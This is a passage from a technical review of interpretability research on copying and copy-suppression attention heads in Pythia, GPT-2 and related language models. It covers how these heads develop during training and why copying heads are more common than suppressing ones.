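To find the source of the wrong preference, they replaced the 160M model's residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with random vectors of the same length. At step 2000, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.167, so the model slightly favored "Mary". In the fully trained model, it lowered the difference from 3.790 to −0.336. The information at the second "John" therefore pushed the model toward the wrong name early in training, but the model later needed it to favor the right one. Because the replacement destroys everything at that position, it can't identify which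 components were using the information badly.

### Copying as a cause of the dip

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for heads that worsened the early preference. They replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement shifted the model toward the right name. This left 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They then kept these lists unchanged and tested the heads on different names and sentences.

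In the test, they replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at the last position with the heads' average outputs on sentences in which no name is repeated. They used an average because the output from a single sentence could introduce a new name, which might itself displace "John". The logit difference rose by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381 in the three models, and each 95% interval excluded zero. On the main set of prompts, the models had favoured the wrong name by 0.753, 0.702 and 0.543. Allowing for the difference in prompts, the selected heads could account for about all of the wrong preference in the smallest model but less than half of it in the 410M model.

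This experiment is good evidence that the heads do harm on new prompts as well as on those used to choose them. The effect also seems specific to these heads. In the 160M model, the selected group changed the logit difference by 1.092, while none of the 200 comparison groups, matched for layer, output and attention to the names, changed it by more than 0.056 on the same prompts.

But a head can harm the right answer without copying anything, so the second experiment used the value-vector test for copying, which gives the selected heads a different name at the first "John". In the 160M model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The changes were about 0.7 in each direction in the 410M model and about 0.4 in the 1B model. As a group, the heads therefore copy the name they attend to, although some may do something else.

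### How the suppressing head develops

To find the main suppressing head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the fully trained models with an average and chose the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. This selected head 8.9 in the 160M model, 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. These three heads attend to the second "John" and lower that name's logit, though the same method could also select a name mover. They resemble head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium more than the negative name movers of GPT-2 Small, which lower the right answer's logit. It isn't known whether they attend to "John" because the model is predicting it, as copy suppression would require.

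They then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. In the 160M model, its attention to the second "John" was 0.0088 at step 2000, when accuracy was lowest.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

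The two halves of the head seem to have matured at different times. Dividing the direct effect by the attention gives −1.6 at step 3000, −6.6 at step 5000 and −6.7 at the end of training. The QK circuit thus appears to have found "John" first, while the OV circuit took up to 2,000 more steps to reach its full strength. (This is a rough calculation, because the direct effect includes what the head writes from other positions.)

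### Putting a mature head into an early model

The suppressing head grew as the model recovered, but that doesn't show that the head could have caused the recovery. In their third experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the fully trained model into the same head at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. They left the rest of that checkpoint unchanged and ran the model normally.

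| Model | Logit difference, early model | With the mature head | Fully trained model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% |

Accuracy rose to 68.7%, 89.3% and 81.0%. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap, and in the 160M model it slightly widened the gap. Amplifying the immature head didn't help much either. Even with that head's output multiplied by 16, the 160M model was right on only 36.3% of prompts, so the head had not yet learned its function.

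A single head therefore learns enough to reverse the wrong preference on most prompts. The result also suggests that the early model already had the information needed to find the repeated name, since the transplanted head had to calculate its attention from the early model's residual stream.

The transplant can't prove that this head was responsible for the recovery during actual training, because many other components changed over the same period. The fully trained models also perform fairly well without it. Replacing its output with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, but accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%. Heads that write the correct name evidently contribute too. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of them along with the suppressing head closed 88.1% of the gap.

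### The effect of when the heads are chosen

The apparent order of development depends partly on how the heads were chosen. Dahiya and Blondin selected the copying heads at the checkpoint where the model was most often wrong, and the suppressing head at the end of training. A head chosen for its strong effect at one checkpoint tends to look weaker at others. Another head could have suppressed "John" early in training and then stopped. The dip doesn't depend on how the heads were chosen, and it means any early suppression was too weak to outweigh the copying.

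They also used the same intervention to track a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads in a 160M model that they trained separately and saved every 50 steps around the dip. The copying group was reliably harmful from step 1800, while the suppressing group became reliably helpful only at step 6000. The shared setup makes the two kinds of head easier to compare, but they had again chosen the suppressing group at the end of training. A fairer test would search for suppressing heads at every checkpoint. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) searches for copy suppression heads at selected checkpoints of four Pythia models.

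This concern is realistic because heads change roles during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identifies induction heads separately at each checkpoint and finds that the heads present when induction first forms overlap with the final set by only about a third. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that early in Pythia-1B's training, head 15.7 is the main carrier of information about whether a subject is singular or plural, but head 13.7 has replaced it by the end.

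In the released 160M model, the group of copying heads that caused the dip eventually helped the model predict the right answer. A copying head could switch in this way without any change to its OV circuit if it attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

### When each kind of head appears

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several kinds of head over a much longer period, 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they identified the heads that mattered for a task and scored them with existing tests, including prefix matching for induction heads, the top-five name test for name movers and copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) for copy suppression heads.

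In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and copy suppression heads appeared over the same period, at varying speeds and strengths. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so this period runs from about step 1000 to step 4000. Head 8.9 of the 160M model became active within it, between steps 2000 and 3000. The lag that Dahiya and Blondin found is therefore compatible with this range, but the range is too broad to confirm such a short lag.

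Tigges and colleagues scaled each score relative to its values at other checkpoints, so their curves show when copying and suppression grew but can't be used to compare the amounts. When classifying heads for the indirect object task, they also set a low threshold for suppression, a CSPA score of 10%. That score is based on a roughly squared error, so a head can reach 10% if the ablation preserves only about 5% of each of its effects.

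The date at which induction heads appear doesn't seem to depend on the size of the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training tokens at that point as

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, give about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. This is earlier than the estimate of 2 billion, probably in part because the formula marks the point where prefix matching starts to rise. Both estimates put induction heads before the low point of the 160M and 410M models, which came at about 4.2 billion tokens. It isn't known how many of the heads that copied "John" were induction heads.

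Copy suppression heads in Pythia also help with the indirect object task, whereas those in GPT-2 Small hurt performance. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads mostly lower the repeated name, which is the subject. This may be part of why copy suppression had looked weak in Pythia when researchers measured how much heads lowered the indirect object's logit, since that measure misses heads that lower the subject's.

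### Roles that outlast the heads

A role can pass from one head to another during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model's performance on the task stayed stable. Its main successor, head 5.9, lost the role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was taking it on. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady through such changes, but they didn't test this.

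They did test whether the model kept solving the task in the same way. For each stage of the indirect object circuit, they measured how much of the total effect came from the expected kinds of head. The shares were generally above 50% and stayed stable as individual heads joined and left the circuit. The share was above 70% at the last stage, where name movers and copy suppression heads write to the logits.

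This is good evidence that the overall method is stable, but not that the balance between copying and suppression is stable. The last stage adds up the absolute effects of both kinds of head, so the total would stay the same if suppression grew and copying shrank by the same amount. The measurements also begin only once every kind of head is present, so they leave out the period when copying seems to have been ahead.

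### Reruns of GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar sequence in two copies of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1500, both models favoured the wrong name, with logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741. Replacing the first feed-forward layer's output with its output from a sentence with no repeated name raised the logit differences by 1.123 and 1.472. Replacing the output of the head that would later matter most (10.10 in one model and 10.7 in the other) changed them by only about −0.002. At the end of training, replacing that head's output lowered them by 1.928 and 1.506.

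They call these two heads suppressing heads, but they chose them based only on the effect of replacement. For the Pythia heads, they also reported attention and direct effects, which rule out the possibility that those heads are name movers. The GPT-2 results lack these measurements, so they show that an important head developed late, but not that it was a suppressing head.

The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker. At an early checkpoint, the model's accuracy was 43.7%, and replacing the residual stream at the second "John" improved the logit difference by only 0.045. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 5.137. The role of that position reversed, as it did in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, but these tests don't identify any copying or suppressing heads.

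A second task gives a closer parallel. The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first one again, so the second capital is a likely wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3000 and ended at 91.7%. A head that suppresses the wrong answer in the trained model had almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin didn't run their copying tests on this task, so the evidence for the full account still comes from one task in three models with at most a billion parameters. They found no reversal on subject-verb agreement.

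### Reproducing the dip from scratch

They also trained small models to find out what kind of data produces a dip. In the simplest version, each example has three symbols. Usually all three are different and the right answer is the last one, so [x, y, z] gives z. In 2% to 10% of examples, the last symbol repeats the first and the right answer is the middle one, so [a, b, a] gives b. In all ten training runs, accuracy on the rare examples fell below chance. In nine, disrupting the last symbol helped at first and hurt later, as disrupting the second "John" had.

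A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce both effects. But "copying" here describes the model's answers, and the experiment doesn't identify copying heads inside the model.

Two other small models, trained only on ordinary web text, went through long periods of favouring the repeated name on average, so the early harm can arise without special examples. But neither recovered strongly, and one still favoured the wrong name when training ended. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first, and suggest that answering this would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

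## Explanations for the difference in frequency

Researchers haven't established why copying heads outnumber suppressing heads in most of the models surveyed. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. Some would explain why suppressing heads form, but not why there are few of them.

### Repetition in text

The simplest explanation is that, in the training data, a word is usually more likely to appear if it has just appeared. A model that has learned nothing else can therefore improve its predictions by raising the logits of the words in its context. Godey and Artzi (2026) estimate in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear earlier in a context of about 4,000 tokens.

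The loss determines what this does to a head's weights. If y is the token that comes next and z_k is the logit of token k, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = ln Σ_k e^(z_k) − z_y

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_j is e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k), which is p_j. The second term contributes −1 if j is the next token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_j is therefore p_j − 1 if j is the next token and p_j otherwise.

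Suppose a head attends to an earlier occurrence of j with weight a. It adds aM_jj to the logit of j, so the slope with respect to the diagonal entry M_jj is a times the slope above. Training moves weights against the slope, so it raises M_jj in proportion to a(1 − p_j) when j comes next and lowers it in proportion to ap_j when another token does. The table adds up these changes over 1,000 occasions, using invented probabilities and leaving out the factor a.

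| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for token j | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| How often j comes next | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Upward pushes | 20 × 0.999 = 19.98 | 200 × 0.70 = 140 |
| Downward pushes | 980 × 0.001 = 0.98 | 800 × 0.30 = 240 |
| Net push | 19 up | 100 down |

Early in training, the model underestimates the probability of repeated words, so a head learns to copy them. Once copying has made the model overestimate repeats in some contexts, a head that attends to the repeated word in those contexts learns to suppress it. If two heads attended to the same tokens in the same contexts, training would push both towards copying or both towards suppression, so a model can have both kinds only if their QK circuits select different contexts. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small selects its contexts by favouring tokens that the model is already predicting.

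The factor a also matters, because training barely changes what a head writes from a token it barely attends to. This may be why attention developed first in the main suppressing head of Pythia 410M. According to *Copying Before Suppression*, that head put 0.72 of its attention on the second "John" at the first measurement after the model's low point, but lowered the name's logit by only 0.25. By the end of training, it put only 0.34 of its attention there but lowered the logit by 2.10.

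This calculation is only an illustration. It holds attention fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, but real training changes attention at the same time. It also assumes that training can adjust M_jj independently, but M's low rank ties its entries together. The push must also pass back through the unembedding matrix, where Godey and Artzi found that it loses over 99% of its size in a model with 135 million parameters.

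Even under these assumptions, the calculation predicts the signs of heads but not their number. The loss depends on the total that the heads add to a logit. One head that adds 3 has the same effect as ten heads that add 0.3 each, or as ten that add 0.4 each and an eleventh that subtracts 1. Repetition therefore explains why the total should be positive for many tokens, but a positive total doesn't require many copying heads.

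The one-layer model in which 10 of 12 heads copied fits this explanation. So do the suppressing heads in the Sudoku-like model, because a digit can't appear twice in a column.

The 60% figure probably overstates how much copying helps. Almost any passage of 4,000 tokens contains "the", so nearly every later "the" counts as a repeat, even though the earlier one is hardly any evidence that another will follow. A fairer estimate would subtract the share of tokens that also appear in the context of an unrelated document. To test directly whether repetition determines the signs of the diagonal entries, one could train models on text edited so that most content words are less likely after they have appeared once. If it does, those models should have mostly negative diagonal entries for content words.

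### A prediction to suppress

Another explanation is that suppressing a token helps little unless something else in the model has already made that token likely. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a wrong token. Removing that token multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − p), so the loss falls by −ln(1 − p). This reduction is about 0.36 when p is 0.30, but only 0.001 when p is 0.001. Copying can help even when the token's initial probability is low. If a token comes next 2% of the time and the model gives it 0.1%, raising its probability to 2% lowers the average loss by about 0.04.

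A copy-suppressing head must also be in a later layer than whatever made the prediction it suppresses, because it reads that prediction through its query. Head 10.7 can read name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but not 10.0, which runs at the same time. In a one-layer model, no head can read another's output, so copy suppression can't occur.

The known suppressing heads are in middle or later layers, as this explanation predicts. The main ones in three Pythia models are in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 11 of 16, counting from zero, and the one in GPT-2 Medium is in layer 19 of 24. But this is weak evidence, because researchers found these heads through their effects on the output, and late heads tend to have larger direct effects. McDougall and colleagues report that every head in layers 0 to 8 of GPT-2 Small has a small direct effect except 8.10, which is a negative head. Name movers are also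 in late layers, so a lack of suitable layers can't fully explain why there are fewer suppressing heads.

Suppression doesn't always depend on copying. In the list-sorting model described earlier, a copying head and a suppressing head work in parallel. In ordinary text, a feed-forward layer might predict a word because it completes a familiar phrase, and a head could suppress that prediction even if no copying head had acted.

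The limitations section of *Copying Before Suppression* gives two possible reasons why copying appears before suppression in training. Suppression may become useful only once the model can make the repeated name available, or the training data may determine the order. The paper's experiments with three symbols lend some support to the second explanation, because the models learned a common copying rule before a rare exception to it. One could test between the two by delaying copying without changing the data, for instance by blocking the attention patterns induction heads need during the first few thousand steps. If suppressing heads then appeared correspondingly late, that would suggest they depend on copying, whereas if their timing didn't change, the data would be the better explanation.

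### One suppressing head for many copying heads

A single suppressing head might also be able to correct many copying heads at once, but none of the studies discussed here tests this conjecture directly.

One explanation relies on the fact that heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. If eight copying heads each add 0.4 to the logit of "love", their combined contribution is 3.2. Apart from normalisation, a later head's query is a linear function of the residual stream, so the eight contributions also add up in the query. The later head can therefore respond to the total without any information about which heads produced it.

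Suppressing heads may be rarer because copying needs more heads than suppression does. There are many reasons to expect a token to repeat, and different copying heads use different ones. An induction head relies on an earlier match, a name mover on a name's role in the sentence, and a concept induction head on finding the end of a word with the right meaning. Each requires a different QK circuit. A copy suppression head only has to compare the current prediction with the words in the context, regardless of what led to the prediction.

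Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses most of the model's vocabulary, across tasks that have little in common. This leaves less for head 11.10 to suppress, so a second suppressing head is less useful than the first.

However, diminishing returns apply to copying heads too, because training stops strengthening them once the model predicts repeats often enough. A single suppressing head is also limited because its attention weights sum to 1, so if the model overestimates three words from the context, the head has to divide its attention among them. It also can't correct copying heads in its own layer or later ones. These limits may partly explain why GPT-2 XL has 23 heads that suppress names, more than one would expect from the simplest version of the conjecture.

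One could test the conjecture by training models that differ only in their number of heads. If each suppressing head acts on the combined output of several copying heads, the number of copying heads should grow faster than the number of suppressing heads as models get larger numbers of both. A test that needs less compute would be to remove different sets of copying heads from one trained model. The suppressing head's response should then depend on how much of the prediction is missing, not on which heads were removed.

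### Overconfidence

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative, of why suppressing heads form. They also warn that a head may have formed for one reason and ended up doing something else. For instance, head 10.7 could have started suppressing related word forms after it had already formed.

The first theory is that suppressing heads stop the model from becoming too confident. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the logit of the more likely one is 5 higher. Its probability is 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007 if it is correct and 5.007 if it is wrong. Raising the difference to 8 reduces the loss by only 0.006 if the token is correct but increases it by 2.99 if the token is wrong. This lowers the average loss only if the token is correct more than 99.8% of the time, so a head that prevented such increases in confidence would be useful.

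The calibration results for GPT-2 Small fit this theory, since head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident. But any head that lowers overly high predictions would have this effect, whatever the reason it formed. The theory must also account for why training produces a separate head instead of weakening the copying heads. One possible reason is that copying heads in the same layer don't receive one another's output, so each may contribute a reasonable amount while the total is too large.

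McDougall and colleagues suggest testing the theory by examining a suppressing head just as it forms and checking whether the wrong tokens it lowers have probabilities so high that further increases would barely help. The Pythia results provide a partial test. Just before head 8.9 of the 160M model began to suppress the repeated name, that name had an average probability of only 2.4% and ranked about 15th in the vocabulary. This was too high for a wrong answer, but far from certain. The head might still have formed in response to other text, so the same measurement on ordinary documents would be more informative.

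### Naive copying

The second theory is that early heads copy too often. Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so a simple head can improve the model by raising the probability of repeating them everywhere, even where they can't come next. Suppressing heads then form to correct the exceptions, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".

This is closely related to overconfidence, since the model predicts a naively copied word too strongly. The theories differ over predictions that don't come from the context. If suppressing heads form to reduce overconfidence in general, some of them should also lower confident predictions of words that haven't appeared. A head could do this by attending to the current position and subtracting part of the prediction stored there. If suppressing heads form to correct copying, they should mostly leave such predictions alone. The late feed-forward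 layers described in *The Hydra Effect* may restrain predictions in general, while suppressing heads restrain predictions of copied words.

McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether suppressing heads emerge when other heads start copying. In Pythia, they emerged during the same period or somewhat later. This is the best evidence for any of the three theories, but it doesn't rule out the overconfidence theory, because a model can't be overconfident about copied words until it starts copying them.

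### A shared embedding matrix

The third theory applies only to models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 Small does. In every transformer, part of the residual stream runs straight from the embedding to the logits. Elhage and colleagues describe this direct path by the matrix W_U W_E, which can help predict, for example, that "Obama" follows "Barack". When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, the direct effect of token i on the logit of token j is the dot product of their embeddings.

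If the embeddings of "love" and "war" are (2, 1) and (1, 2), then after "love" the direct path adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to the logit of "love" and 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 to the logit of "war". It favours repeating the current word, although words rarely follow themselves. In general, a token adds the squared length of its embedding to its own logit, which is always positive. A head could cancel this by attending to the current token and lowering its logit.

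The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford copies of GPT-2, each of which uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. But Pythia models have suppressing heads without sharing the matrix, so sharing can't be the only reason these heads form. Sharing also doesn't seem to affect the ratio of copying to suppressing heads much. GPT-2 XL shares the matrix and the two large Pythia models don't, yet all three have similar ratios for names.

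The theory also fits poorly with the behavior of the trained GPT-2 Small. Deleting the raw embedding after the first feed-forward layer lowered the loss very slightly. If later heads were cancelling a self-prediction in that embedding, they should have overcorrected once it was gone, and the loss should have risen. Head 10.7 also attends to earlier words, such as "love" from the position of "and". These results don't show what happened early in training, when the head might have attended mainly to the current token. Examining training checkpoints of models with a shared matrix could settle that.

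The function words that head 10.7 barely suppresses don't favour any one theory, because all three can account for them, as McDougall and colleagues point out. These words have short unembedding vectors, so the model may be less confident about them, and the direct path barely favours their repetition. There would also be no reason for early heads to copy them naively.

### A model with a built-in copying module

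Godey and Artzi changed the need for copying heads by giving models a separate module that copies. Their Copy-Paste Language Models have the usual layers, but after the last one the module assigns probabilities to positions in the context and proposes the tokens found there. If p_LM is the ordinary prediction and p_CP is the module's proposal, the final probability of token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ p_CP(v)

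where the model chooses λ, between 0 and 1, at each step.

The module cannot suppress one particular token. If λ is 0.2 and the ordinary prediction gives "love" a probability of 0.30, the module raises that probability to 0.44 by proposing "love" with certainty. If it proposes something else, the probability of "love" falls to 0.24, but the probability of every other token it does not propose is also multiplied by 0.8, so "love" stays ahead of them.

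To count induction heads, Godey and Artzi gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. They counted a head if, during the repeat, it put on average more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The models with the copying module had 4 such heads and predicted the repeated tokens better than ordinary models of the same size, which had 13 to 15.

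Both kinds of model learned from the same text, so the number of copying heads must depend on what else in the model can copy as well as on how much the text repeats. However, the module may have changed more than the need for copying. Most of its benefit disappeared when the researchers blocked the training signal from it to the earlier layers. That signal could have changed which heads formed even if the module had not taken over any of their copying.

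The result isn't yet evidence about the ratio of copying heads to suppressing heads. The induction score measures only where a head attends, so it doesn't distinguish copying heads from anti-induction heads. Some of the 13 to 15 heads could be suppressing heads.

Counting the suppressing heads in these models would help test whether suppression depends on copying. The module acts after the last layer, so no attention head can read its output. If suppressing heads form mainly in response to copying heads' predictions, the models with the module should have fewer suppressing heads. Godey and Artzi have released their models, and Elhelo and Geva's weight test could be a starting point for the count. The count wouldn't help test the theory about shared matrices, because all of these models have shared matrices.

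### Attention weights that can be negative

Softmax attention weights are positive, so subtraction has to come from the OV circuit, and a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to can't easily copy others as well. *ZeroS Linear Attention* (Lu et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that a single layer with strictly positive weights can't express subtraction. This is true within one head, whose output is always a weighted average of the value vectors passed through W_O, but not of a whole layer, because a second head with a negative OV circuit can subtract what the first one adds.

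*More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024) introduces Cog Attention, which allows negative attention weights. A single head can then add information from one token and subtract information from another by giving them weights of opposite sign. The paper compares a softmax head and a Cog Attention head that both deleted information. The softmax head did this through its OV circuit, which had an eigenvalue score of −0.95, and it deleted useful tokens along with the unwanted ones. The Cog Attention head had a score of +0.78 and deleted information by giving tokens negative weights.

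If attention weights can be negative, the sign of a head's OV circuit does not by itself determine whether the head copies or suppresses. A head that gives "Mary" a weight of −0.5 and has a diagonal entry of +4 for "Mary" lowers that token's logit by 2. A head with a weight of +0.5 and an entry of −4 has the same effect. The usual tests would count the first head as a copying head, even though it suppresses "Mary" here.

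If suppressing heads exist because softmax can't produce negative attention weights, models with signed attention should have fewer heads that only suppress and more that both copy and suppress. Establishing this would require counting how often each head raises and lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, in two models that differ only in their type of attention. Comparing two heads would not be enough.

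Some evidence suggests that negative weights are useful, but not that models depend on them heavily. *XCTFormer* (2026) describes a time-series model in which about half of the attention weights start out negative, and many stay negative throughout training. Allowing negative weights improved performance by about 1.3% over a version that set them to zero. The model has no vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence about copying words. The weights may also have stayed negative partly because training hardly changed their distribution.

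### Whether the tests create the difference

The difference in frequency could also come partly from how researchers look for heads. They developed most of the tests to find copying, and a search for helpful components can miss suppressing heads. Whether they notice a head also depends on the task they study. Merullo and colleagues found that head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium was much less important in the coloured objects task than in the indirect object task, so someone who had studied only the coloured objects task could easily have overlooked it.

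Tests based on negative eigenvalues can also overcount suppression heads by including heads that don't suppress words. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attend mainly to the current token. They suggest that these heads may be clearing space in the residual stream, which needn't involve correcting a prediction. Information stays in the stream unless a component removes it, and many components share the space. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

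The strongest evidence that the difference is not purely an artefact is Elhelo and Geva's survey, which tested for copying and suppression in the same way and found more heads that copy names than suppress them in most of its models. A bias in favour of copying is unlikely to have produced this result unless suppressing heads spread their effects over related words more than copying heads do. This is possible, since head 10.7 often suppresses a related word more than the one it attends to.

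An easy check would be to treat "Wrap", "wrap" and "wrapping" as one word and repeat the count for both signs. If the gap between copying and suppressing heads closed, the original test would have caused it. The choice of test could matter most for ordinary words and for the Llama-3.1 models, where the evidence for a gap is weakest.
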